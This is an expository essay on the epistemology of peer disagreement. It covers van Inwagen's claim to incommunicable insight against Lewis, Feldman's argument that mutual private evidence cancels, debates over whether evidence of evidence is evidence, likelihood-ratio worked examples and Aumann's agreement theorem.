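# When Both Sides of a Disagreement Claim Private Evidence

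## Private evidence and why it seems to favour one's own view

The epistemology of disagreement asks what a person should believe on learning that someone just as able and well informed believes the opposite, as when two weather forecasters disagree about the weekend. Philosophers took the subject up as a group only in this century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). Much of their work concerns people who have the same facts and arguments. The question gets harder when one person has, or thinks they have, further evidence that they cannot share, which philosophers call private evidence. A standard case is the disagreement about free will between two American philosophers, Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis.

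### Van Inwagen and Lewis

Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist. He holds that if determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, then nobody has free will. Lewis was a compatibilist, who thought that people could act freely even in a deterministic world. They discussed the question in many conversations and a long correspondence, and Lewis wrote a paper on it that van Inwagen greatly admired. Van Inwagen came to have no doubt that Lewis perfectly understood every argument for incompatibilism that van Inwagen knew, yet Lewis still disagreed. Van Inwagen also thought Lewis formidably intelligent, so he could not explain the disagreement by Lewis's failure to understand those arguments or by a lack of ability.

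In *Quam dilecta* (1994), van Inwagen asked how he could go on believing what he did under these conditions. He asked again in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996) and offered an answer. His "best guess" was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis, for all his merits, lacked. The insight would have to be incommunicable, because van Inwagen had done all he could to communicate it, and Lewis had understood everything he said without being persuaded.

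He did not hold this guess firmly, and in later work he found it hard to believe. In 1996 he was confident that his question must have some good answer, because the alternative was philosophical scepticism, his term for the condition of people who have listened to many philosophical debates and never declared a winner. Van Inwagen admits that he does not want to end up in that condition, and not wanting a conclusion is no evidence against it. But he also points out that the problem would extend well beyond philosophy. Learned and honest people disagree about whether capital punishment deters, and two archaeologists examining the same neolithic artifact may disagree about whether its owners used it in a fertility rite or for winding flax. Anyone who thinks that van Inwagen should have become an agnostic about free will has to explain why the archaeologists, and most people with political opinions,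 should not suspend judgement too.

### Peers, credences and the two main views

The vocabulary of the debate is easier to learn from a smaller case, which the philosopher David Christensen devised and Helen De Cruz retells in *Religious Disagreement*. Two friends finish a restaurant meal and work out in their heads what each of them owes. One calculates $23 and the other $26.

The friends are *epistemic peers* if they are about equally able and well informed on the question in dispute, here a piece of mental arithmetic. A track record can show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to the same homework problem. Each has been right in 40% of those cases, and both have been wrong in the other 20%. *Shared evidence* is the facts and arguments both sides have, such as the printed bill. A *credence* is a degree of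 confidence, from 0 to 100%. The first friend might have a credence of 80% that the answer is $23.

A *seeming* is the experience of something striking one as true, before any argument for it. For example, the figure of $23 may just look right to someone who glances at the total. Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, pays particular attention to what he calls evidential seemings, in which a body of evidence seems to someone to support one conclusion and not another. Two jurors can remember the same testimony and have opposite seemings about what it supports. *Private evidence* is evidence that a person has and cannot, or at present does not, pass on to the other side. Evidential seemings are natural candidates, because a juror can tell another that the case looks weak to her but cannot make it look weak to him.

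A *symmetry-breaker* is anything that gives one peer good reason to favour their own view over the other's. If the second friend took a phone call halfway through the sum, the call is a symmetry-breaker for the first.

When peers have no symmetry-breaker, the *conciliatory view* requires a person who disagrees with a peer to move towards the peer or suspend judgment. In De Cruz's example, an atheist learns that an equally thoughtful philosopher believes in God, and the atheist's credence in atheism drops from 90% to 70%. On the *steadfast view*, a person may sometimes keep a belief despite a peer's disagreement, so the atheist might stay at 90%. The two views are closer than their names suggest. Richard Feldman and Ted Warfield observe in their edited collection *Disagreement* (2010) that nobody defends ignoring one's peers in every case, and that a peer who was distracted puts little pressure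 on anyone to defer. Even a person who holds the conciliatory view can therefore keep a belief if there is a symmetry-breaker, such as the peer's distraction. Private evidence interests both camps because, if it is a symmetry-breaker, people who have it may keep their beliefs on either view.

Gary Gutting, who coined the term "epistemic peer" in 1982, had in mind people who match in intellectual virtues such as thoroughness. When De Cruz surveyed academic philosophers, 60% of them favoured a definition along those lines. Many later writers use a stricter sense, set out by Feldman and Warfield, in which peers have all the same evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. Peers in the strict sense cannot have different private evidence, so the problem arises only in the looser sense. There, two people can be equally likely to get a question right while knowing somewhat different things,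 as long as the advantages on each side roughly balance. Van Inwagen and Lewis can therefore be peers in the looser sense even if one of them has an insight that the other lacks.

### Evidence that will not go into words

One can question whether an incommunicable insight is evidence at all. A familiar view, which van Inwagen calls the courtroom-and-laboratory conception, is that evidence consists of things anyone can examine, such as photographs, meter readings and sworn witness statements. This view also covers arguments, since anyone who has read and understood an argument has whatever evidence it provides. If there is no other kind of evidence, then Lewis had all the evidence van Inwagen had.

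Van Inwagen thinks the picture is too narrow, and his chapter in the Feldman and Warfield volume gives three examples of evidence that it leaves out. First, he sometimes knows that his wife is angry when no one else does, and he cannot explain how he knows. The second example is the chicken sexer, a stock figure in the theory of knowledge, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex but cannot say what he is going by. Van Inwagen was not sure that such people exist; his students who grew up on farms gave him conflicting reports. The third is the mathematician who is certain of a proposition before being able to prove it. Such mathematicians often do find a proof later, so it seems likely that they had some sort of evidence all along.

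Van Inwagen gives an awkward illustration of the mathematical example. He says the logician Kurt Gödel was convinced that the continuum, the set of all real numbers, has the size mathematicians call aleph-2. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that claim, so no ordinary proof could have confirmed Gödel's conviction, as one did in the cases that support van Inwagen.

The husband is also entitled to call his hunch evidence because his wife turns out to be angry when he asks her, and the chicken sexer is entitled to do so because the chicks he called female grow into hens. Nothing comparable happens with free will. The examples are therefore good grounds for believing that people can have evidence they cannot put into words, but weaker grounds for believing that van Inwagen's conviction about determinism is a case of it. Van Inwagen himself concludes only that what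 holds for everyday evidence may hold for philosophical evidence too.

### Evidence that someone has simply not passed on

Plenty of evidence is private only because the person who has it hasn't shared it yet. Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), imagines two people, Early and Late, who both watch the six o'clock news and hear a forecast of rain for the next day. Early goes to bed. Late stays up for the late news, which carries a revised forecast of no rain. In the morning they disagree about the weather, and each is reasonable given what each has heard. Once Late mentions the revised forecast, Early has that evidence too, and it is hard to see how they could still disagree and both be reasonable.

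Whitaker reserves the term "private evidence" for evidence that a person cannot share despite their best efforts, which would exclude Late's forecast. The wider definition given above also includes evidence that a person could share but has not. It has the advantage of covering cases such as a doctor who must keep information about a patient confidential. But the two kinds call for different treatment. When people simply have not shared their evidence, the obvious remedy is to talk, which may resolve the disagreement, but more talking will not help if they cannot share it.

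Real cases often fall somewhere between. People can describe their religious experiences, and since 1969 a research centre named after Alister Hardy has collected more than 6,000 such reports. Yet De Cruz remarks that it is hard to convey the force of the experience to anyone else. Someone who reads that a person saw an awesome white light gains some evidence, but not the same evidence as the person who saw it. Evidence can also be hard to share because there is so much of it. Feldman points out that in any realistic case a person's total evidence is a long and complicated story, much of it difficult to put into words. A surgeon with thirty years' experience could describe any one of her operations to a colleague, but not all of them.

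It is easy to claim too early that one's evidence is incommunicable. Whitaker suspects that people rarely disclose all their evidence, even when they could, since few people, philosophers included, spend years going over one dispute with one opponent. Someone who says "I can't explain it, but I know" usually has not tried very hard to explain. Van Inwagen and Lewis did try, over many years, which makes their disagreement a better test case than most.

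### Why private evidence looks like a way out

Private evidence is attractive because of a principle about shared evidence, which Feldman calls the Uniqueness Thesis. According to this thesis, a given body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any proposition: belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment. If this is right, two people with exactly the same evidence cannot both be reasonable in holding opposite beliefs. Van Inwagen presents a version of this difficulty in the Feldman and Warfield volume.

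1. If it was rational for Lewis to be a compatibilist, then his evidence did not direct him away from compatibilism.
2. In that case, his evidence did not direct him towards incompatibilism either.
3. Van Inwagen has the same evidence as Lewis.
4. So van Inwagen's evidence does not direct him towards incompatibilism, and it is hard to see how he can be rational in accepting it.

Van Inwagen could avoid the conclusion by denying the first step, but he would then have to call Lewis irrational, which he refuses to do. He also does not believe that Lewis was less able than he is, and he is unwilling to call his own belief irrational. Private evidence lets him deny the third step instead. If he has some evidence that Lewis lacked, their evidence differed, so both could be reasonable even if the Uniqueness Thesis is true.

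It also lets him disagree with Lewis without insulting him. Van Inwagen compares a case in which you and I both believe, on the same good evidence, that a woman called Jane is honest, until I stumble on a well-hidden document proving that she has been defrauding her employers. You still believe something false, but you aren't stupid or careless, and nobody could blame you for not having seen the document. In the same way, he suggests, some "neural quirk" might have enabled him to see that one proposition about free will entails another, although he cannot formulate what he sees. Lewis's mind would work just as well as his but lack this accidental feature.

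Not everyone thinks that van Inwagen needs the quirk. Whitaker rejects the Uniqueness Thesis, partly because two careful people may assess the same evidence as well as they can and still arrive at credences of 60% and 70%, and it seems odd to insist that one of them must have reasoned badly. If a single body of evidence can make opposite beliefs reasonable, then van Inwagen and Lewis could both have been reasonable with no private evidence at all. But this gives van Inwagen less than he wants. If the evidence permits either belief, then something other than the evidence led him to his, and he imagines the ghost of W. K. Clifford, the Victorian mathematician who thought it always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, telling him that he might as well have tossed a coin. An insight, by contrast, would give him a reason to think incompatibilism true, and so to keep believing it, even while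 he grants that Lewis was reasonable to believe the opposite on the evidence Lewis had.

If the two sides' evidence differs, both can be reasonable, although at most one of them is right, and each can apparently keep their view. But Lewis could have made the same claim as van Inwagen, that he had an insight into free will which he couldn't communicate and which the other lacked. Once both of them know this, the apparent advantage of private evidence seems to vanish, as Feldman argues it does.

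## The argument that mutual private evidence cancels

Feldman came to the question of private evidence through his teaching. The undergraduates in his course on religion disagreed about God and still thought one another's beliefs reasonable, and he wanted to know whether they could be right about that. Perhaps the theists and the atheists each had private evidence, if only a strong sense that the arguments they had all heard came down on one side. Feldman allows that people may have such evidence, but he argues that it does not entitle them to go on disagreeing once they know about each other's. He does not number his steps, but they come to this:

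1. Each of the two peers knows that the other has private evidence.
2. Knowing that evidence for a claim exists is itself evidence for the claim.
3. Without a reason to rank one person's private evidence above the other's, the two count equally.
4. The fact that one of them is my own is not such a reason.
5. So both peers should suspend judgment.

De Cruz applies this to free will, saying that Lewis may have insights that van Inwagen doesn't. She adds that if van Inwagen thinks he has an insight Lewis lacks, he no longer regards Lewis as a peer on this question, however much he admires him.

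"May have" is weaker than premise 1, that each peer knows about the other's private evidence. Someone whose opponent has never claimed a special insight might doubt that the opponent has one. But Lewis understood every argument van Inwagen had and still found compatibilism more convincing. If van Inwagen's sense of which view the arguments support is private evidence, then Lewis plainly had some too.

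### The two detectives and the dean

In one of the two cases Feldman uses to support his argument, two detectives are investigating a crime that only Lefty or Righty can have committed. One detective has strong evidence against Lefty, the other has strong evidence against Righty, and each reasonably believes that her own suspect is guilty. Then each learns that her colleague has evidence against the other man. Feldman says that if the evidence is equally good, both should suspend judgment. If a detective still believes Lefty is guilty, despite having no reason to think her colleague's evidence is worse, she is favouring her own evidence just because she had it first.

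This case supports premises 2 and 3. The first detective doesn't need to read her colleague's file, because learning that it exists is enough to shake her confidence in Lefty's guilt. She is then in much the same position as a single detective with both files on her desk, who obviously should not pick a culprit. Feldman adds that it makes no difference which file the single detective reads first. If she reads about Lefty on Monday and forms a belief, having formed it first gives her no extra reason to keep it when the file on Righty arrives on Tuesday.

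The detective example gives less support to premise 4. Nobody thinks a file is better evidence because it is in their own drawer, but van Inwagen's insight is an experience, and one might think that a person's own experiences can count for them in a way that other people's cannot.

Feldman's other case is about experience. Two colleagues with comparable eyesight, who know each other to be honest, are looking out of a window at the quad. One seems to see the dean in the middle of it, where he often stands. The other seems to see nobody there. Until they speak, each one's belief is reasonable. After they speak, Feldman thinks, both should suspend judgment about whether the dean is there, because they know that either the first is seeing things or the second is missing something, but neither can tell which.

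The colleague who sees the dean cannot share her visual experience, which may stay just as vivid after the conversation. Even so, it gives her no reason to think that the fault lies in her colleague's eyes rather than her own. This is premise 4, and the case makes it hard to deny, at least for eyesight. Suspending judgment is easier to accept in the quad case than in philosophy, because the colleagues can walk downstairs and look. Van Inwagen and Lewis had no comparable way to settle their disagreement, which makes Feldman's conclusion less welcome in their case but no less likely to be correct.

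### Rosen on what still seems obvious

Some philosophers think that a seeming can justify a belief even after such an encounter. Gideon Rosen, whom Feldman quotes, imagines reflecting on an ethos that prizes cruelty and asking whether people could rationally hold it. If cruelty still strikes him as self-evidently wrong afterwards, Rosen says, that seeming is a powerful ground for his conviction, even though people who lack it may be fully justified in thinking otherwise.

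Feldman answers that each side can say this. The theist finds it obvious that the arguments favour God's existence, and the atheist finds the opposite obvious. If the theist knows this and keeps her belief anyway, she must reason that the atheist has one insight and she has another, and that she may believe hers because, "gosh darn it, my insight supports P." Feldman thinks that keeping a belief for that reason shows stubbornness.

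Feldman can accept that obviousness counts for something. Rosen's claim that a surviving seeming is *some* reason to keep a belief is compatible with Feldman's argument, since an equal reason on the other side can offset a real one. The two disagree only if Rosen means that the seeming is enough reason to keep the belief.

Rosen's example makes that stronger claim seem more plausible than it is. Most readers will agree that they may go on condemning cruelty whatever its admirers say. Feldman agrees but explains it differently. He thinks the admirer of cruelty is missing something, and that discussing the rest of that person's beliefs in detail would probably reveal enough oddities to discredit the whole outlook. If so, the admirer isn't a peer, and the example doesn't show what to do when someone as sensible as Lewis finds the opposite view obvious.

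### Christensen on who is more likely to be wrong

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by asking instead which of the two people is more likely to have made a mistake.

Suppose your watch, a one-year-old Acme that has always kept good time, shows 4:10. Your friend's watch, also a one-year-old Acme with an equally good record, shows 4:20. You now have as much evidence that your watch is slow as that hers is fast, and it makes no difference which one is yours.

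A watch is separate from its owner, but people have to assess a disagreement using their own beliefs. Christensen therefore turns to two weather forecasters who have equally good records and are about to study the same data. They consider in advance who would be more likely to have made a mistake if one put the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Each would say that both are equally likely. They then do their analyses and arrive at these figures. The first forecaster now has in mind a convincing line of reasoning for 55%, and she cannot feel the force of her colleague's reasoning in the same way. But she knew beforehand that if they disagreed she would find her own reasoning convincing, so the fact that she does gives her no new reason to think that her colleague made the mistake.

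Van Inwagen's insight is more like another of Christensen's examples. Some people can do extraordinary calculations in their heads without being aware of following any method. Christensen imagines two who can just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate but very occasionally wrong. One day, one sees that a number is prime and the other sees that it is not. Neither can explain the insight to the other, and each still has it after they talk. Christensen thinks that each should still become less confident, because each knows that the other's record is as good.

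Cases like these lead him to a rule later known as Independence. When I judge whether a disagreement is due to my error or my peer's, I should not rely on the reasoning behind my own view of the disputed matter. The forecaster may not argue that the data support 55%, so her colleague, who said 45%, must have blundered. If she sets the disputed reasoning aside and finds that she and her colleague are equally likely to have erred, she should move her credence about halfway towards her colleague's.

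Independence still allows symmetry-breakers. In a variant of the restaurant case, your friend announces that each person's share is $450, which is more than the entire bill. You can dismiss this answer, and Christensen thinks doing so doesn't violate Independence. You have checked your result against common sense, a check that is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and you have good reason to doubt that your friend has done the same. You are relying on a fact about how reliable your method is.

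Strong conviction alone does not justify holding firm in a disagreement. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket carries three numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket, find that the total does not match the winning number, and remain almost certain that she has lost. She does the same sum and says that she has won. If you know that she isn't joking, your confidence should fall sharply, even though it started above 99.9999%, because a mistake in her addition is no more likely than a mistake in yours.

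Van Inwagen's guess does not pass this test. Christensen observes that the only reason van Inwagen offers for thinking that his opponents lack an insight he has is that they reject his conclusion. The forecaster could use the same reasoning to conclude that her colleague had become less reliable.

Thomas Kelly, a critic of conciliatory views, objects that the symmetry may be an illusion. If one person has assessed the evidence correctly and the other has not, it is unclear why the one who got it right should give way. Christensen replies that a diner could say the same after 17 expert calculators had unanimously rejected his figure. Christensen thinks it would be grossly irrational for the diner to remain as confident as before, even if this happened to be the one time he was right and they were all wrong.

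Christensen's argument is useful to anyone who doubts premise 1 or premise 2, because it doesn't depend on whether Lewis had private evidence or whether evidence of evidence is evidence. On his account, van Inwagen has to become less confident as long as Lewis disagrees with him and, as far as anyone can tell without first settling the free will question, Lewis is no more likely than van Inwagen to be mistaken.

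### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

Feldman sums up premise 2 in the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". Premise 2 has drawn more technical criticism than the rest of his argument. One counterexample in Fitelson (2011), *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, uses a pack of cards. A dealer draws a card at random and shows it to John. You learn only that the card is black.

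Learning that the card is black raises the chance that it is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. John knows which card it is, so the chance that he knows it is the ace of spades rises by the same amount. If he knows that, he has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. So you have gained evidence that John has a piece of evidence that it is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace is the same as before, since 2 in 26 equals 4 in 52, so your evidence about John's evidence is not evidence that the card is an ace.

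Feldman's more cautious revised principle holds that if you have evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim, then you have some evidence or other for the claim yourself. Comesaña and Tal's *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)* argues that this is true but worthless. For instance, learning that the card is black tells you that it is not the jack of hearts, and that fact on its own makes an ace very slightly more likely. Whatever you learn, it follows that either that thing or the disputed claim is true, and this "either-or" statement supports the disputed claim. By this standard, van Inwagen would have some evidence for compatibilism if he learned that it was raining in Paris, and Feldman needs Lewis's insight to count for more than that.

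Tal and Comesaña look for a better version in a longer paper, *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*. They distinguish having evidence for one specific item of evidence from having evidence that there is some evidence or other. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John has one specific item, the knowledge that it is the ace of spades. It does not make it more likely that he has some conclusive evidence that the card is an ace, because he would have that with any of the four aces, and the colour has ruled out two of them. People who disagree with a peer usually have the second kind of evidence, since they have reason to think that the peer has some evidence but often do not know what it is.

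An example by the philosopher William Roche requires a further change. Suppose that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black then raises the chance that John has conclusive evidence that it is an ace, but it doesn't make an ace more likely. Tal and Comesaña conclude that the principle should concern what evidence exists, regardless of who has it. They find an exception even to this version. If you learn that there is evidence that it rained in a certain place a million years ago, but also that it did not rain, you have learned that evidence for rain exists without gaining evidence for rain.

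Their final version therefore includes an exception. Evidence that there is evidence for a claim is evidence for the claim, unless it also acts as a defeater, meaning that it removes or weakens the support that the existence of such evidence would otherwise give.

Moretti objects even to this in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*. The claim that Aristotle snored supports the longer claim that Aristotle snored and there is a mouse in Moretti's house, which entails that there is a mouse. But Aristotle's snoring is not evidence of a mouse. The answer that Tal and Comesaña gave to Fitelson seems to apply here too, since the snoring supports one specific, contrived piece of evidence without making it more likely that there is good evidence of a mouse. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks that Moretti's objection fails but constructs another counterexample.

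### How little Feldman needs

The search for an exceptionless principle may well fail, but Feldman needs only a principle about honest peers, not one about every possible pair of claims. If someone who tends to get questions of a certain kind right reports having evidence for a claim, and nothing suggests that the evidence is misleading, then the report counts to some extent in favour of the claim. Anyone who rejects this would have to say that a sharp-eyed colleague's report of seeing nobody on the quad is no reason at all to doubt that the dean is there.

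Premise 2 holds for the peer if they are at all more likely to report such an insight when the claim is true than when it is false. The size of that difference matters when calculating whether the two sides' evidence cancels.

Van Inwagen could hardly object to this, since he relies on something similar. His insight supports his belief only if people are likelier to have an insight in favour of incompatibilism when incompatibilism is true. In that case, he needs to explain why the same doesn't hold for Lewis and compatibilism. Any explanation would be a reason for ranking his insight above Lewis's, and so would bear on premise 3.

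Eder and Brössel's *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence* describes a case in which something does suggest that the evidence is misleading. In their version of the detective story, Melina has evidence against Lefty. She also knows that the chief of police is having a secret affair with him, so she has refused to look at evidence the chief offered her. Another detective, Vincent, then tells her that he and the chief have found evidence against Righty. Melina learns that this evidence exists, but she need not change her mind. The affair would lead her to expect such evidence even if Lefty were guilty, since the police might have planted it.

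The story shows that evidence of evidence is not always evidence. It doesn't count against Feldman, because Melina has a reason to think that the other side's evidence is the faulty one, which is what he says a detective needs. Eder and Brössel also describe two lazy referees, Silvia and Wolfgang, who each assess half of a research project. When Silvia learns that Wolfgang's half looked good too, she should become considerably more confident that the project has gone well, even though she hasn't seen what he saw.

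To get clear results, Eder and Brössel assume that everyone involved would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. They note that patients often know more than their doctors about where and how much it hurts, but doctors do not simply defer to them because they do not trust patients to interpret what they know. The assumption is a strong one to make about van Inwagen and Lewis, whose private evidence may consist largely of how the shared arguments strike each of them. But if van Inwagen distrusts the way Lewis weighs arguments, he is again claiming an advantage over Lewis, and Feldman will ask what grounds he has for it.

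Whitaker is more doubtful about premise 2. He argues that evidence of evidence may not bear directly on the disputed claim, though he thinks there is something important about it. Chen and Worsnip take the opposite view in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*. Philosophers usually treat a peer's disagreement as a sign that one may have reasoned badly. Chen and Worsnip agree, but think it can also be ordinary evidence about the disputed question. In their view, philosophers have overlooked this, which has made conciliatory views seem easier to resist than they are. The weak form of premise 2 fits their account well. A colleague who reports an empty quad gives you some reason to think the quad is empty, as well as reason to doubt your eyesight.

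### Where the disagreement lies

The dispute over Feldman's argument is therefore mainly about premise 3, that the two bodies of private evidence count equally, and premise 4, that it makes no difference which of them is one's own.

Premise 3 covers more than Feldman's examples establish. The colleagues at the window know that their eyesight is comparable, and the savants know that their records are equally good, so they have positive grounds for giving the two sides equal weight. Under Premise 3, however, the weights are equal whenever nobody has grounds for ranking them. No one has checked van Inwagen's or Lewis's insights about free will against the right answers, so there is no record to compare. Feldman would say that van Inwagen is then not justified in favouring his own insight. An opponent may reply that not knowing which of two things is heavier is different from knowing that they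 weigh the same, and that one side's private evidence may in fact be stronger. But unequal evidence would not let anyone ignore the other side. Christensen imagines two people who have polled comparable groups of voters and got conflicting results, which he calls an instance of Feldman's principle. He thinks a pollster should still move substantially towards her friend's result if the friend's sample was a little smaller.

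Those who reject premise 4 say that having evidence puts a person in a different position from merely knowing that someone else has it. The case of the dean counts against their view, but it involves two people known to have equally good eyesight, and they can ask whether it also applies to philosophical insights.

The argument for suspending judgment also requires that no other evidence favour either side. The detectives have only their two files, but Feldman accepts that in some disputes the shared evidence still favours one side after the private evidence has cancelled. He thinks that anyone who carefully examines the evidence for astrology and ends up believing in it has made a mistake, and a critic of astrology need not suspend judgment on meeting such a person.

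He is less sure about his own atheism. He says that to defend it against equally thoughtful theists, he would have to be justified in accepting an explanation of why their insights are the mistaken ones, such as that religious belief arises from a psychological need. He is inclined to believe such an explanation, but admits that the more he thinks about it, the less confident he is that he is in a position to judge.

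## What exact cancellation requires

Feldman's two detectives have equally good evidence, but he offers no measure of how good evidence is. The likelihood ratio from probability theory is one such measure. We can use it to work out when private evidence on opposite sides cancels exactly, and what credence the two people should then have.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose two art dealers, Ann and Ben, disagree about whether a painting is genuine. Ann has consulted an expert in confidence, and he thinks it is. She knows from his record that he calls 80% of genuine paintings genuine, but also 20% of fakes. His verdict is therefore four times as likely if the painting is genuine as if it is fake, so Ann's evidence has a *likelihood ratio* of 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Ben has consulted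 a different expert with an equally good record, who thinks the painting is a fake. Ben's evidence is four times as likely if the painting is fake, so its likelihood ratio for the claim that the painting is genuine is 1/4.

To use these ratios, Ann and Ben need to express their credences as *odds*, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A credence of 80% is odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, give the version of Bayes' theorem that applies to odds:

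new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If both dealers start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, Ann's expert takes her to 4 to 1 (80%) and Ben's takes him to 1 to 4 (20%). After they tell each other what their experts said, each multiplies the starting odds by both ratios. Since 4 × 1/4 = 1, both go back to 50%.

Exact cancellation requires four conditions. Ann and Ben must start from the same credence. If she had started at 70% and he at 40%, the experts' verdicts would still cancel, but the dealers would return to those starting figures and still disagree. The two ratios must also be equal in size, and the reports must be honest and reach the other person accurately.

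The remaining condition is that the experts' errors are independent given the truth. Among genuine paintings, one expert is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is, and the same holds among fakes. This condition matters even when the experts disagree and so cannot both be wrong. Suppose a skilled forger tends to fool both at once. Each expert still misjudges 20% of genuine paintings and 20% of fakes, but both are wrong about 12% of fakes and only 4% of genuine paintings. If the painting is genuine, there is a 16% chance that only Ben's expert is wrong. If it is a fake, there is an 8% chance that only Ann's expert is wrong. The split verdict is then twice as likely for a genuine painting, so dealers who started at 50% should end at 67%.

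### Back to the shared evidence

Most disputes do not start at 50%. Suppose both dealers have read the painting's sale records and agree that the records make it 70% likely to be genuine, which is odds of 7 to 3. Ann's expert raises her odds to 28 to 3, about 90%, and Ben's lowers his to 7 to 12, about 37%. When the dealers exchange verdicts, the ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel as before, and both return to 70%.

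They should not go to 50%, because the sale records still count. They also should not average 90% and 37%, which would give about 64%. Easwaran and colleagues propose another shortcut, called Upco, in which each person multiplies their own odds by the other's. This works well when two people start at even odds and have independent evidence, and *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes conditions in which it amounts to adding the other person's evidence to one's own. But Ann and Ben would get odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, because both their credences already reflect the sale records and multiplying the odds counts those records twice. Easwaran and colleagues offer a modified rule for peers who share background knowledge.

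When private evidence cancels out, Feldman's peers should suspend judgment only if the shared evidence favours neither side. Similarly, Kelly (2006) argues that if the original evidence made a claim more probable than not, adding two opposed opinions of equal weight leaves it more probable than not.

The dealers could return to 70% because they agreed about what the records showed. But often each side's private evidence is an impression of what the shared evidence supports. Suppose Ann and Ben have no experts, only the sale records. The records seem to Ann to make the painting 80% likely to be genuine, and to Ben to make it 20% likely. If they set these impressions aside, they have no agreed figure to return to, because they disagree about how strongly the records support the claim.

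In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Kelly discusses a case in which two people with the same evidence have credences of 80% and 20%, and 20% is the correct response to that evidence. He argues that once their opinions are part of the total evidence, more of that evidence favours agnosticism, so the reasonable credence for both moves from 20% towards 50%. He thinks it should stop short of 50% because the original evidence still counts. He therefore rejects the view, which he calls tempting, that the two opinions cancel and leave 20% as the reasonable credence.

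Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, thinks that the person at 20% should move to 50%. She did read the evidence correctly, but she has nothing to show that she did and her peer did not, and she can revise only as her evidence supports. Cohen is less sure about the person who misread the evidence, who perhaps ought to move to 20%.

Kelly may be right about what the total evidence supports, but the dealers would find his answer hard to use. Ann would have to know what the records support before she could tell how far from 50% her credence should be. Cohen's rule requires only the two credences, which both dealers know. Even his rule leads to suspension only because 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%. If the dealers had read the records as supporting 90% and 60%, splitting the difference would leave both at 75%.

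Van Inwagen and Lewis could be in either position. If each had a separate insight into free will, and the insights were equally strong, both should return to the level of confidence that the published arguments support. If the insight was a sense of which view those arguments support, they have no such level to return to, and the case for suspending judgment is stronger.

### When a report may be wrong

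The dealers again start at 50% and have experts who are right 80% of the time, but this time they exchange verdicts over a bad telephone line. Each has a 90% chance of hearing the other's verdict correctly and a 10% chance of mishearing "genuine" as "fake" or the reverse.

Ann hears that Ben's expert called the painting a fake. If it is a fake, she had a 74% chance of hearing this: 72% that the expert was right and she heard correctly, plus 2% that he was wrong and she misheard. If the painting is genuine, the chance was 26%. The report is therefore 74/26, or about 2.8, times as likely if the painting is a fake as if it is genuine. If the line had been clear, the ratio would have been 4. Her own expert's verdict still favors genuine by 4 to 1, so her odds that the painting is genuine are 4/2.8, or about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 58%. Ben reasons in the same way and ends up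 at about 42% for genuine.

| Chance of hearing the report correctly | Strength of the report | Ann's final credence | Ben's final credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 3.3 | 54% | 46% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 58% | 42% |
| 75% | 1.9 | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 80% | 20% |

Here each person is right to give their own evidence more weight, and each knows the other is doing the same. But this advantage comes entirely from the telephone line, and it disappears if each can find out what the other now believes.

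Suppose a reliable friend tells Ben that Ann is at 58%. Depending on what her expert said and what she heard on the telephone, she could have ended at roughly 92%, 58%, 42% or 8%. Only an expert who said "genuine" and a report that sounded like "fake" would have put her at 58%, so Ben now knows for certain what her expert said. If Ann learns that he is at 42%, she can work out his expert's verdict the same way. Both then return to 50%.

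### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that something similar happens in general. If two people start with the same credences, revise them by Bayes' theorem, and have common knowledge of their present credences in a claim, then those present credences are equal. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

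The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that, as a matter of common knowledge, contains the truth. This set divides into the pieces of information that Ann might have. Since her credence is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever piece she has, say 60%. The claim then has a 60% chance of being true within every piece, and therefore within the whole set. The same set also divides into the pieces of information that Ben might have, so by the same reasoning his credence must equal the claim's chance within the whole set, which is 60%.

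Knowing each other's credences isn't enough, as a card version of Aumann's own example shows. Someone draws a card from four numbered 1 to 4, and the question is whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of thing the other learns. Suppose the card is the 1. Ann's credence is 1/2, as it would be for either pair. Ben's is 1/3, because he knows only that the card is not the 4. Each can work out the other's credence. But Ben can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Ann would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls the credences mutual knowledge but not common knowledge.

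If Ben announces "one third", Ann learns nothing new and repeats "one half". If the card had been the 3, his announcement would have ruled out the 4 and she would have dropped to 0. Ben can therefore infer from her answer that the card is the 1 or the 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

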